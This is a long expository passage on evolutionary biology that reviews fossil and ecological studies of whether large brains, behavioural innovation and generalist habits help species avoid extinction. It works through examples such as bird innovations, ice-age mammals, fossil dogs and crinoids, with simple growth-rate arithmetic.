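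*Slowly but Surely* (2025), a comparison of primate species, found that those with larger brains start breeding later but lose fewer of their young. Better survival can allow each female to leave as many descendants over her lifetime despite the late start, but it does not make up for the lower maximum rate of population growth. If every female leaves two daughters that go on to breed, a population reduced to a tenth of its size needs just over three generations to recover. That is about 10 years if a generation lasts three years, and 40 if it lasts twelve. A large-brained primate species may therefore have steadier numbers in ordinary years but take much longer to recover from a disaster.

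### Inventive birds

Brain size is an indirect measure of what an animal does. Simon Ducatez and colleagues (2020) instead counted reports of birds behaving in new ways. They searched 204 ornithology journals for notes that described a food or feeding technique in words such as "novel" or "not noted before", and collected more than 3,800 cases. In New Zealand, for example, cormorants timed their fishing to the movements of ferries, whose propellers left fish confused and easy to catch. In Saskatchewan, warblers survived a cold spell by eating dormant flies in a heated milking parlour.

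The researchers compared these records with the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which grades species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". Among 8,641 species, those with at least one recorded innovation were at lower risk of extinction and were more likely to have stable or growing populations. Among the 1,248 species with recorded innovations, those with more were at lower risk. Small changes, such as eating a new food, seemed to help about as much as new techniques.

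Inventive birds suffered less from habitat destruction, the main threat to birds, but inventiveness made no detectable difference to the effects of invasive species or overexploitation, which includes hunting and trapping. This makes sense because the measure of inventiveness was based on feeding. Finding new foods can help a bird that has lost its usual food, but it doesn't protect the bird from hunters.

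People have many more chances to report an innovation by a common bird near a city than by a rare one in a remote forest, so rarity could lower a species' innovation count, rather than a lack of innovation making the species rare. Ducatez and colleagues allowed for the number of papers about each species, its region and whether it lives in cities, and the result held. It also held when they left out species that the Red List classes as threatened because of their small ranges. They did not correct directly for population size, though, so some of this bias may remain.

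An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no such protection. Nicolakakis, Sol and Lefebvre (2003), in *Behavioural flexibility predicts species richness in birds, but not extinction risk*, used 1,787 innovations to compare large groups of birds, some with thousands of species, instead of single species. More innovative groups contained more species, and therefore more threatened species. Once the researchers accounted for the number of species in each group, neither innovation nor brain size predicted extinction risk.

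Much of the difference between the two studies is probably because Nicolakakis and colleagues compared whole groups instead of individual species. They calculated that differences between individual species accounted for at least 78% of the variation in innovation counts in every region. Averaging over a whole group hides most of that variation and leaves only about 33 data points. The 2020 study had over twice as many innovations and could compare an innovative species with its less innovative relatives.

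The older result still suggests another way inventiveness could protect a lineage. Birds that take up a new habit expose themselves to new selection pressures, and their descendants may become a separate species. A clade with many species is less likely to lose them all, as in Raup's example of random extinction. Inventiveness might therefore help a clade last without making any one of its species safer. Nicolakakis and colleagues found that larger groups had proportionately fewer threatened species, but they could not establish that inventiveness was the reason.

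### Animals released in unfamiliar places

People have moved thousands of animals to places where their species had never lived, and many of these introductions failed. The animals face unfamiliar food, predators and diseases all at once, so introductions are a reasonable test of how well animals cope with novelty. In studies published in 2005 and 2008, Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds and mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves.

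Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, extended the test to amphibians and reptiles. They examined 561 introductions of 72 species and accounted for the number of attempts to introduce a species to a place, since repeated attempts make success more likely. Larger-brained species did better in six of the seven regions. In three of those six, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, and two of these regions had only one or two recorded failures.

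In the seventh region, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food may be scarcer there, which would make a large brain harder to support. If so, a large brain could be a burden in a new environment with little food, even though it helps animals exploit one where food is plentiful.

The benefit may not have come from intelligence. Reptiles and amphibians lack the large forebrains that mammals and birds use for complex learning, and a larger brain may have given them sharper senses or better coordination instead. Those would still count as greater agency, but they would be weaker evidence that inventiveness protects species from extinction.

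### The large mammals of the last ice age

Introductions show whether a new population can take hold, but testing whether large brains protect whole species requires including species that died out. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Giant ground sloths, mastodons and many other large animals died out in this period, as the climate changed and humans spread across the world. The researchers estimated brain size from the volume of the brain cavity, which survives in fossil skulls.

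The living species had larger brains than extinct species of the same body size. How much larger depends on the comparison:

| What the model allows for | Extra brain volume in living species |
| --- | --- |
| Body size | 83% |
| Body size and the order each species belongs to | 53% |
| Body size and the full family tree | 14% |

The advantage shrinks because related species tend to have similar brains and similar fates. If ten sloth species with 100-millilitre brains all went extinct, and ten carnivore species of the same weight with 200-millilitre brains all survived, the survivors' brains would be twice as large. But neither group would contain both survivors and victims to compare. The twenty species would provide only one independent comparison, between sloths and carnivores, which also differ in diet, speed and much else.

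Similarly, in the real data, the orders with the smallest brains, which included the sloths, the armoured glyptodonts and the giant relatives of wombats, lost nearly all their large members. They lived mainly in South America and Australia, where extinctions were especially severe and the animals had no experience of human hunters. The 83% figure therefore combines the effects of brain size, geography and ancestry. The 14% figure comes closer to measuring the difference brain size made between otherwise similar animals. It is still statistically significant, so the correction does not remove the advantage altogether.

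Dembitzer and colleagues found that body size predicted extinction much better than brain size did. A model using body mass and ancestry scored 0.81 out of 1 on their measure of fit, and adding brain size raised the score to 0.84. They found no sign that brains had evolved faster in species that survived than in those that went extinct, and concluded that large brains evolved for other reasons and happened to help species survive.

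Abelson found a similar advantage over a much longer period. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports a study of 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains relative to their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period. In the largest tenth of species, though, a bigger brain made little difference. This is some evidence against the claim that big brains saved the largest ice-age mammals from extinction, although carnivores may not be typical of large mammals.

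### Why big-brained mammals are in danger now

In living mammals, by contrast, *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, as measured by Red List status, especially if their bodies were small. Big-brained mammals also tend to breed slowly, so this correlation can't show whether the brain itself raises the risk of extinction.

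Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues tried to separate these effects in 474 living mammal species. They used path analysis, in which researchers draw diagrams with arrows between traits that might influence one another and test which diagram fits the data best. For example, if a diagram shows brain size affecting extinction risk only through the length of pregnancy and the age of weaning, species that match in those two respects should be equally vulnerable on average, whatever their brain size. If they are not, the diagram is wrong or incomplete.

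A trait's total effect is its direct effect plus its indirect effects, and each indirect effect is the product of the effects along its path. For example, using invented numbers, if one extra unit of brain size lengthens pregnancy by 0.5 units, and each extra unit of pregnancy length raises vulnerability by 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If larger brains also helped animals survive through clever behaviour, their direct effect on vulnerability would be negative. A direct effect of −0.2 would cancel the indirect effect, while −0.3 would make the total −0.1, so larger brains would reduce vulnerability overall.

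In the best-fitting diagrams, larger brains led to longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and longer pregnancies and later weaning led to greater vulnerability. There was no sign of a direct benefit to set against this. The same indirect path appeared when the researchers looked separately at carnivores, at primates and at the group that includes deer, cattle and antelopes. In primates, a larger brain also had a direct association with higher risk, which the study does not explain. (Humans are the conspicuous exception.)

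This is good evidence that slow reproduction makes large-brained mammals vulnerable, but weaker evidence that their intelligence does not help. In a second analysis with similar data, the estimated direct effect of brain size was 0.41, but the plausible range ran from −1.07 to 2.11, wide enough to include a substantial benefit. Path analysis also depends on the researchers correctly assuming which variables affect which.

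More recent evidence from Nigeria agrees but is harder to interpret. Asanbe (2026), in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, studied 314 species and found that those with larger brains were at greater risk overall and more likely to face threats from farming, hunting, building and climate change. But Asanbe counted a species as threatened by farming if its Red List profile mentioned farming at all, however minor the effect. The results for individual threats may therefore reflect which animals encounter a threat, or which ones researchers have described in most detail, rather than which cope badly with it. Asanbe also used total brain mass and excluded traits that were too strongly correlated with one another, so brain mass may partly reflect body size.

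### The species missing from the data

Studies that include extinct mammals tend to find that large brains help species survive, while studies of living mammals find that they don't. In *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*, Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of species could explain this difference. They listed 210 mammals weighing at least a kilogram that lived in tropical forests during the last 130,000 years or would live there now if humans had not intervened. They used range maps and automatic cameras at 64 forest sites to work out which species still survive worldwide, in each region and at each site.

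When the researchers included every species, small brains increased the risk of extinction at all three scales. When they excluded species that had died out worldwide from the analysis of regional losses, as a study of living animals would, the effect of brain size disappeared.

This is a form of survivorship bias. Suppose a region once had 100 large-brained and 100 small-brained species, and 20 of the large-brained and 60 of the small-brained ones have died out. Now 28 of the 80 surviving large-brained species and 10 of the 40 surviving small-brained ones are in danger. A biologist who looks only at living species sees a risk of 35% for large-brained species and 25% for small-brained ones, and concludes that large brains are harmful. Over the whole period, though, 48 of the large-brained species are extinct or in danger, compared with 70 of the small-brained ones.

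The small-brained species that survived may also be unusual. Perhaps they breed quickly or live in trees, where hunters have trouble reaching them. They would then be safer today than the large-brained survivors for reasons unrelated to their brains.

In the model where large brains reduced the risk of extinction, Schowanek and colleagues also found that long generations increased it. We would expect this if both accounts of the brain are right: among species that breed at the same rate, those with larger brains last longer, but larger-brained species usually breed more slowly. The evidence is thin in places, since only 11 of the 210 species have gone extinct worldwide and the researchers had to estimate missing trait data from related species.

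Survivorship bias can't fully explain the difference between these findings. Leaving out the extinct species eliminated the advantage of large brains in the tropical forests but did not reverse it, whereas Abelson found a clear disadvantage in living mammals. Slow reproduction is the most likely reason for the remaining difference.

### Brains after the asteroid

Birds and mammals survived the asteroid impact that caused the end-Cretaceous extinction. Because they now have the largest brains of any land animals relative to body size, people have often supposed that intelligence saved them.

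Some evidence from birds supports the idea that larger brains protect species from extinction. Torres and colleagues (2021), in *Bird neurocranial and body mass evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, described a nearly complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed seabird that lived about 70 million years ago and whose lineage died out. Most early bird skulls are crushed, so this one gave an unusually good view of the brain. *Ichthyornis* lacked the greatly expanded forebrain that all living birds have. According to Inside Science, this expanded forebrain may have been the key to their survival.

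Raup's complaint about dinosaurs and mammals also applies here, since any feature that all living birds share and *Ichthyornis* lacked could explain their survival equally well. *Whence the birds*, a 2025 review of bird origins, notes that researchers have traditionally linked the reshaping of the bird brain to flight. The forebrain might have helped birds find food in a devastated landscape, or it might have accompanied some other trait that did.

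Evidence from mammals, however, suggests that larger brains don't protect species from extinction. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand et al., 2022) is based on CT scans of fossil skulls, 28 from the ten million years after the extinction and 96 from the Eocene epoch that followed. Mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because body size increased faster than brain size. Much larger brains evolved only in the Eocene, independently in several lineages and with expanded sensory regions.

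Bertrand and colleagues suggest that body size was more useful than intelligence while many niches were vacant, and that larger brains became worthwhile once competition increased. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) goes further and describes large brains as probably a handicap just after the extinction, because they need so much food. The fossils support the first idea better than the second. They show that mammals could take over from the dinosaurs without unusually large brains, but to show that large brains were a handicap, researchers would need to compare the mammals that died in the extinction with those that survived.

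A fall in relative brain size also doesn't necessarily mean that the animals became less capable. If a mammal's body doubles in weight and its brain grows by a third, its relative brain size falls. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) cites earlier experiments on mammals and birds in which self-control depended on total brain size and had little to do with relative brain size. Most of the extinction studies use relative size, which may be the wrong measure of what an animal can work out.

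### Which differences matter

Birds and mammals face different threats, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Habitat destruction is the main danger to birds, and the threat that inventiveness seems to protect them against. Of the 273 mammal species with listed threats in Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' data, 228 were threatened by hunting or other direct exploitation. Longer pregnancies and later weaning raised the risk for these species. Only 40 species faced habitat loss without exploitation, and just 11 of those were officially threatened, so the study had little chance of detecting any protection against habitat loss like that suggested by the bird results.

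Large brains may also be less of a burden for birds than for mammals. In many bird species, both parents, and sometimes other adults, feed chicks that hatch helpless. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues note that among these species, those with larger brains do not have fewer offspring. A mammal mother provides more of the energy for a large-brained infant herself, through pregnancy and milk.

The type of threat does not explain the ice-age result, however. If humans hunted the giant mammals to extinction, as many researchers believe, large brains seem to have helped species survive hunting then, though they do not appear to now. Perhaps clever animals could learn to avoid people with spears but have no good defence against guns and roads. Climate change may instead have caused more of the ice-age losses than hunting did, or the remaining 14% advantage may reflect some other trait. Dembitzer and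 colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

The comparisons between species cannot show that animals survived because of a decision they made, so researchers have to follow individuals to test this. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) review such work in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* and find only partial evidence that better cognition raises survival or reproduction. One of the best examples is the mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food for the winter. Chickadees that do better in tests of spatial memory are more likely to live until spring, and the differences in memory are partly genetic.

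Chickadees use their memory to solve a problem that their ancestors faced every year. A marine heatwave in Shark Bay, Western Australia, was closer to a shock, and dolphins that used sponges as foraging tools were more likely to survive it than those that did not. But sponge use was an established skill, so this is better evidence for the benefit of a wide repertoire than for the benefit of inventing new behaviour in an emergency. New responses can also be wrong, particularly when once-reliable cues become misleading.

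Most studies of individuals last only two or three years. Sol and colleagues point out that the benefits of cognition may come mainly from rare, severe events, which such short studies will usually miss.

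## Do generalists outlast specialists?

An animal can survive a bad year without learning anything new if it already eats many foods or tolerates many conditions. In 1944 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson proposed that groups with broad ways of life tend to outlast groups with narrow ones, a rule he called "the survival of the relatively unspecialized". The fossil record mostly supports the rule, but the advantage is usually modest, and much of it may come from the larger areas that generalists tend to occupy.

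### How a specialist can do better on average and still die out

A body that is very good at one task is usually worse at others. A dog's main lower cheek tooth has a blade for slicing meat and a basin for grinding plants, so a longer blade leaves less room for grinding. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, a review of how flowering plants cope with unpredictable environments, explains that specialists do better than generalists when conditions are stable and suit them. When conditions change, a specialist's success varies more from year to year.

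That variation lowers long-run growth because populations grow by multiplication. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A specialist's numbers multiply by 1.8 in a good year and 0.4 in a bad one, while a generalist's multiply by 1.2 and 0.9.

| | Good year | Bad year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

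The geometric mean is the steady yearly rate that would produce the same long-run result. Here it is the square root of the product of the good-year and bad-year rates. One good year and one bad year multiply the number of specialists by 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the number of generalists by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. After ten good years and ten bad years, in any order, 1,000 specialists shrink to about 37 and 1,000 generalists grow to about 2,160.

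The specialist's higher average comes from a few lucky sequences of years. Over two years, 1,000 specialists become 3,240 if both years are good, 720 if one is good and one is bad, and 160 if both are bad. The average over the four equally likely sequences is 1,210, yet three of the four end with fewer than 1,000 animals.

The specialist can still come out ahead, but only if more than two-thirds of years are good. It gains on the generalist by a factor of 1.5 in each good year and falls behind by a factor of 2.25 in each bad one. Since 2.25 is 1.5 squared, one bad year cancels the gains from two good years.

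The geometric mean is a less reliable guide to survival than to growth. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 individuals that could die out by chance. In one test, a generalist's numbers multiplied by about 0.8 every generation, while a specialist's multiplied by either 0.6 or 1.0. The generalist had the higher geometric mean and survived more often for the first 30 generations, but the specialist survived more often after about 40. Both populations were shrinking, and a run of good luck can keep a variable population going longer. The differences were so small that the researchers needed a million simulated runs to confirm them. The generalist has a more basic advantage in the example above, because its geometric mean is above 1 while the specialist's is below 1, so the specialist will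 eventually die out.

*Fossil evidence for trait diversification in an adaptive radiation* (2025) found that generalists persisted alongside specialists among the cichlid fish of Lake Victoria, whose many species descend from a generalist. Fossil teeth show that a variety of feeding specialists evolved there within about 3,000 years. The reasoning above might suggest that specialists replace generalists once an environment settles down, but the cichlids are not a clean test of this because the lake was still changing during that time.

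### Two thousand mammals

Smits (2015) tested Simpson's rule on nearly 2,000 species of North American land mammals from the last 66 million years. The study estimated how diet, body size, way of moving and geographic range affected how long a species lasted. It also accounted for when each species arose and how closely it was related to the others.

Omnivores had the lowest expected extinction risk, as the rule predicts. In Smits's model, a trait changes a species' expected duration by a factor of exp(−β/α). Here β is the trait's effect on extinction risk, and α, estimated at 1.29, describes how risk changes as a species ages. Converting the estimates in this way gives a sense of their size:

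| Comparison | β, with 95% range | Expected duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omnivores against carnivores | −0.12 (−0.33 to 0.09) | About 10% longer (from 7% shorter to 29% longer) |
| Herbivores against carnivores | 0.09 (−0.09 to 0.27) | About 7% shorter (from 19% shorter to 7% longer) |
| Ground-dwelling species against tree-dwelling ones | −0.28 (−0.47 to −0.09) | About 24% longer (7% to 44%) |
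| Wide range against narrow range | −0.53 (−0.69 to −0.38) | About 51% longer (34% to 71%) |

(The wide and narrow ranges are two standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between a species in the top sixth for range and one in the bottom sixth.)

Smits concludes that generalists did last longer, but the evidence from diet alone is weak. The estimated advantage of omnivores over carnivores is small, and the data are compatible with no advantage at all. The estimated gap between omnivores and herbivores is larger, at about 18%. Smits also suggests that omnivores may have few distinctive features, so palaeontologists may give one name to a succession of species. That would make omnivores seem to last longer than they did.

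Living in trees was more clearly a disadvantage, but the model cannot distinguish between two possible reasons. Tree-dwellers may always have been at greater risk, or they may have been hit especially hard when North America changed from mostly closed to mostly open country during this period.

Which specialists do badly also depends on the threat. Smits estimated that carnivores lasted slightly longer than herbivores. But Schowanek and colleagues found that carnivores were more likely to go extinct among large tropical forest mammals, which humans have affected heavily.

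### Forty million years of dogs

Comparing species within one family avoids many of the differences between, say, a bear and a mouse. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations in North American fossil canids* (Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh, 2018) compares species within the dog family, which arose in North America about 40 million years ago and produced more than 130 species there. Some had teeth suited to a diet of over 70% meat, some to less than 50%, and the generalists fell in between.

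The researchers scored each species on a carnivory index, using the length of its slicing blades, the size of its grinding surfaces and the depth of its jaw. They calibrated the index on 45 living species with known diets. "Specialist" here describes anatomy, so a dog with teeth modified for grinding plants counts as one even if it ate many kinds of plants. They also adjusted each species' duration for gaps in the fossil record and left out species known from only one site.

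A plot of species duration against carnivory formed a triangle. Short-lived species occurred at every level of carnivory, but the longest-lived had intermediate diets. *Cormocyon copei* lasted longest, at about 13 million years. The three species with the most plant-adapted teeth lasted between 1.6 and 2.7 million years, compared with a median of 3.7 million for the family.

Ordinary regression found no relationship between carnivory and duration, which can happen when the plotted points form a triangle. A short fossil record is ambiguous, since the species may have died out quickly or may just have left few fossils, but a long record is harder to produce by accident. Balisi and colleagues therefore used quantile regression to examine the upper edge of the triangle. This method can fit a line that about 90% of species fall below, which shows how the durations of the longest-lasting species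 change with diet.

On the meat-eating side, that line fell from about 11.5 million years at the median diet to about 6.8 million one unit further along the index. The decline was statistically significant for the 80% and 90% lines but not for the 60% or 70% lines. Durations also tended to fall on the plant-eating side, but that trend was not significant, perhaps because few species there had fossils complete enough to score.

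The researchers excluded three heavily carnivorous species from the regressions because they lasted unusually long for such specialized animals, between 6.2 and 8.7 million years. This weakens the result, since those species count against the hypothesis. A separate analysis of 77 species included them. In that analysis, body mass and carnivory together explained about 13% of the variation in duration, and adding the share of fossil sites where each species occurred raised this to 21%. Specialization therefore seems to have made many dog species die out sooner, but most of the variation in duration had other causes.

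### Sea lilies that could feed anywhere

Crinoids, or sea lilies, are relatives of starfish that catch drifting food with feathery arms. *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* (Colles, Liow and Prinzing, 2009) reviews fossil studies, including one that compared five crinoid groups from the early Carboniferous, roughly 340 million years ago. That study measured how broad each group's habits were partly by counting the types of sediment in which its species occurred, since different sediments form in different environments.

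Two of the groups had arms with fine side branches that worked well in strong currents but restricted them to fast-moving water. Two others lacked these branches and could feed in both fast and slow water. Species in these generalist groups lasted up to 45% longer, a difference of about 1.0 million years (±0.7 million). The fifth group also lacked side branches, but its species lasted the shortest time, apparently because they were specialized for deeper water. Five groups are a small sample, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

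In another chapter of the same dissertation, Smits found a similar pattern among brachiopods from much of the Paleozoic era. Genera without a strong preference for either shallow inland seas or the open ocean survived better than genera that strongly preferred one. This held for genera that arose at every stage of the period studied.

Yet one of the specialist crinoid groups became dominant later in the Paleozoic and gave rise to the crinoids that survived beyond that era. Its species appeared and died out faster, which may have produced more new forms for selection to act on. The group's success could also be due to chance. Either way, a group can outlast others even if its individual species go extinct sooner.

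### Is it the range that protects them?

Generalists often live over wider areas than specialists, and a wide range protects species whatever their habits. In the earlier example, if the specialist lived in four places with independent weather and its young spread evenly among them each year, a bad year would rarely affect every place at once. The specialist's geometric mean would rise from 0.85 to about 1.04, level with the generalist in a single place. With enough places it would approach 1.10, higher than the generalist could ever reach. A disaster that struck all the places together would remove this protection, much as mass extinctions reduce the benefit of a wide range.

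Saupe, Qiao and colleagues (2015), in *Niche breadth and geographic range size as determinants of species survival*, tried to separate the effects of range and tolerance on species survival. They studied 92 species of clams and snails that lived in the western Atlantic about three million years ago, some of which have since died out. For each species, they estimated the fundamental niche (the conditions it could tolerate) and the realized niche (the conditions in which it actually lived).

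Saupe and colleagues found that range size was a key predictor of species survival, followed by the breadth of the realized niche (the conditions a species actually lives in) and the amount of suitable habitat left during the last ice age. The breadth of the fundamental niche (the conditions a species can tolerate) was not a significant predictor. They suggest that tolerating many conditions may protect a species only if it occupies the places where those conditions exist. Barriers, competitors or poor dispersal can confine a tolerant species to a small area.

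Other evidence gives a similar ranking. In *Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity*, Harnik, Simpson and Payne (2012) found that geographic range had the most effect on the extinction of marine genera, breadth of habitat had less, and local abundance had little. *Using functional traits and phylogeny to understand local extinction risk* followed 548 local populations of dragonflies and damselflies, of which 164 disappeared between surveys. Species with broad niches had larger ranges and lost about 30% of their populations, compared with about 40% for species with narrow niches, but this difference could have been due to chance.

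Tolerance may still matter despite these results, because it may give a species its range. If a snail survives because its tolerance lets it settle along a whole coast, a model that includes both tolerance and range will attribute most of that survival to range. Heim and Peters (2011) argue for this indirect effect in *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera*. Causation can also run the other way. Colles and colleagues point out that a species that spreads easily encounters many habitats and may become a generalist as a result.

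A species that lasts longer has more time to leave fossils in more places, so it can seem more widespread than it was at any one moment. For this reason, *The impact of geographic range, sampling, ecology, and time on extinction risk* (2017) warns against measuring a species' range by adding up all the places where it ever occurred. Both Smits and Balisi and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring range within separate time intervals.

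Some evidence suggests that living in a wider range of habitats helps species survive, apart from the benefit of a large geographic range. In *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (2026), range size and habitat breadth were the two most reliable predictors of extinction risk in species found only on islands. Species that lived in fewer habitats were generally at greater risk even when the researchers excluded those that the Red List counts as threatened because of their small ranges, although the effect was only marginal in mammals.

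### Why researchers disagree about specialists

Colles and colleagues compared three kinds of research on whether specialists are at risk. The last column below counts only studies without the main biases the team identified.

| Type of research | What it compares | Usual result | Less biased studies in which specialists decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ecology of living species | Habits and population trends, usually over decades | Specialists decline | 73% |
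| Palaeontology | Habits and survival in the fossil record | Specialists had shorter durations in 10 of 16 studies and survived major extinctions less well in 4 of 6 | 45% |
| Phylogenetics | Specialists and generalists on evolutionary family trees | About 80% of studies find that specialization is not a dead end | 43% |

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. If ecologists have seen a species only twice, they can have recorded it in no more than two habitats, however many it uses. A common species with fifty sightings will look more like a generalist. Rare species are also more likely to be in decline, so specialization can appear linked to decline even if it has no effect. In studies that use family trees, researchers have to infer the habits of most ancestors from living descendants, and they often sort species into two categories, which can exaggerate how easily specialists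 turn back into generalists.

In studies of living species, habitat specialists are at greater risk than diet specialists. An insect that eats only one plant may be able to switch to another with similar chemistry if that plant disappears, whereas a lost marsh or forest is harder to replace.

Much of the remaining disagreement may arise because some researchers compare species and others compare clades. Suppose a generalist clade loses 10% of its species every million years and gains 12%, while a specialist clade loses 20% and gains 25%. Ecologists would see that a specialist species lasts about half as long, while phylogeneticists would see that the specialist clade grows faster. If a disaster then stopped new species from forming, the specialist clade would shrink twice as fast as the generalist one.

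Research on microbes has not settled whether generalists outlast specialists. In *Niche breadth specialization impacts ecological and evolutionary adaptation following environmental change* (2024), generalists coped better with a short-term change, but over evolutionary time they diversified at the same rate as specialists. *Ecological and evolutionary processes involved in shaping microbial habitat generalists and specialists* (2024) used family trees of microbes from urban parks and estimated much lower extinction rates for specialists than for generalists. Such estimates are indirect because the trees contain only living lineages.

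### A varied group is different from a flexible individual

A species may eat many foods because each individual eats all of them, or because different individuals specialize in different foods. Colles and colleagues note that the second kind of species gets the efficiency of specialists and can still shift between foods if one runs out. They knew of no study of species declines that had distinguished between the two kinds.

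The same distinction applies to clades. Matthew Knope of the University of Hawaii at Hilo and colleagues (2020) compared 19,992 genera of fossil marine animals and 30,074 living ones. They sorted the animals into ways of life based on where the animals lived relative to the sea floor, how much they moved and how they got food (Scientific American, *Ability to Take on Diverse Roles May Be Key*). They then counted the ways of life in each large group and tracked how fast its genera appeared and died out over about 500 million years.

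The groups with the most ways of life produced new genera more slowly than other groups, though biologists had generally expected them to be the fastest. They also lost fewer genera, especially in mass extinctions. Groups with many genera that all lived in much the same way lost the most. According to Stanford Earth's *How did marine animals become so diverse?*, for much of the first 300 million years the richest groups were those that formed new species fastest, and they did not necessarily have more ways of life than other groups. The present link between variety in ways of life and richness developed during and after the major mass extinctions.

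Knope compares this to an investor's portfolio, in which a crash in one market leaves the other investments standing. Suppose two clades each have ten species, and a catastrophe has a 50% chance of wiping out any given way of life. If all ten species in a clade live in the same way, the whole clade has a 50% chance of disappearing. If each lives differently, and each way of life succeeds or fails independently, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. Both clades lose five species on average, so variety protects the clade without making any of its species safer. (Ecologists use the term response diversity for a similar kind of variation among members of an ecosystem that do the same job.)

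Stanford Earth reports that Knope attributes survival to belonging to an "ecologically flexible group", but a group can be flexible in this way without any individual changing what it does. Molluscs include burrowing clams and swimming squid. When the sea floor becomes uninhabitable, a clam cannot start swimming in the open ocean, but the group survives because some of its members already live elsewhere.

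A flexible individual has to notice that conditions have changed, find a response that works and carry it out in time. It also has to maintain the organs its extra options require. A varied group avoids these demands but may lose most of its members. Flexible individuals can also share a weakness. Ten populations of a clever animal may live in ten different ways, yet a disease that attacks the species could kill all of them. Knope's result is therefore strong evidence for the value of variety within a clade, but weak evidence about whether capable individuals survive better.

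A single plant can spread its risk without making decisions or predicting droughts. Some desert annuals produce seeds that do not all germinate in the same year. The dormant seeds reduce the plant's success in a wet year, but they can survive a drought that kills every seedling.

### Agency and generality

Niche breadth is one proxy for agency because an animal with more responses to choose from should be able to live in more ways. But an animal can have considerable agency and still be a specialist, as some large fossil dogs were. A large hunter needs considerable agency to find prey, choose a target and overpower it. It also needs a lot of food. Above a body mass of about 21 kilograms, small prey generally cannot supply enough energy to make up for the energy spent catching it. Larger dogs could kill animals that a fox could not, but they came to depend on that large prey.

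Its anatomy then made the change hard to reverse. The most carnivorous dogs, such as *Epicyon*, had greatly reduced or lost their grinding molars, and lineages rarely regain teeth once they have lost them. An *Epicyon* might have been clever enough to find roots and berries when prey was scarce, but it was badly equipped to live on them. (Even so, *Epicyon haydeni* was one of the three unusually long-lasting specialists, so a powerful hunter was not doomed to disappear quickly.)

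Simple organisms can have little agency but broad tolerance. Foraminifera are single-celled organisms, many of which drift in the ocean. They have no brain and very few ways to change their situation. Yet Colles and colleagues report that those that tolerated a wider range of temperatures, salt levels and nutrients survived better. The generalist crinoids owed their breadth to the shape of their arms and probably had no more ability to make choices than their specialist relatives.

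Agency can widen a niche, as it did for the birds that learned to eat new foods, but it can also narrow one. Colles and colleagues suggest that some animals are specialists because they have time to search for the best food, while animals in a hurry have to accept whatever they find. If the best food disappears, a choosy animal can start eating something else, unlike a specialist that lacks the teeth or digestive enzymes for other foods.

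This could also explain some of the disagreement about specialists. Palaeontologists often infer specialization from anatomy, so many of the specialists they study had bodies that limited what they could eat. Phylogeneticists often study insects and parasites that live on particular hosts, and these may more often specialize by choice. Colles and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to find out which living specialists can switch when their usual food or habitat disappears.

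## How can the ability to respond make a lineage more fragile?

Large brains need a lot of food, and large-brained mammals tend to breed slowly. But agency can do harm even without these drawbacks. An animal can respond wrongly to its surroundings, or avoid a problem so skilfully that it removes the pressure that would have made its descendants tougher. Biologists have worked out at least five ways in which a capable or well-protected lineage can become fragile. Most of the evidence comes from models and simulations, which show that these effects can occur under stated conditions but not how often they have driven real species extinct.

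### When a whole population follows the same cue

Many animals and plants act on indirect signs of what is coming. A bird that nests when the days reach a certain length starts before the caterpillars its chicks will eat have hatched. It relies on day length, which has usually predicted when the caterpillars will appear.

Suppose every member of a population follows one such cue. When the cue is right, their numbers multiply by 1.5 in that generation, and when it is wrong, they multiply by 0.5. A fixed type ignores the cue and always multiplies by 1.0. If the cue is right in a fraction p of generations, the followers grow in the long run only if

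1.5^p × 0.5^(1 − p) > 1

This requires the cue to be right more than about 63% of the time. If it is right half the time, the followers' average multiplier is 1.0, the same as the fixed type's. But one right and one wrong generation together multiply their numbers by 0.75, so after ten generations only about 24% of the population is left. (This is the same effect of multiplication that penalised the specialist in good and bad years.)

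The decline disappears if individuals err independently. Suppose each animal reads its own cue, which is also right half the time. In every generation, about half the animals are right and half are wrong, so the population multiplies by (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.0 and stays level. The table shows what happens to 1,000 animals over ten generations:

| How often the cue is right | Everyone follows one cue | Each animal errs independently | Fixed type |
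| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2,136 | 6,192 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 712 | 2,594 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 237 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 79 | 349 | 1,000 |

Following a cue that is 60% accurate makes the population grow if individuals' errors are independent and shrink if everyone shares them, even though individuals are equally well informed in both cases. If the cue is wrong more often than right, the population declines in both cases.

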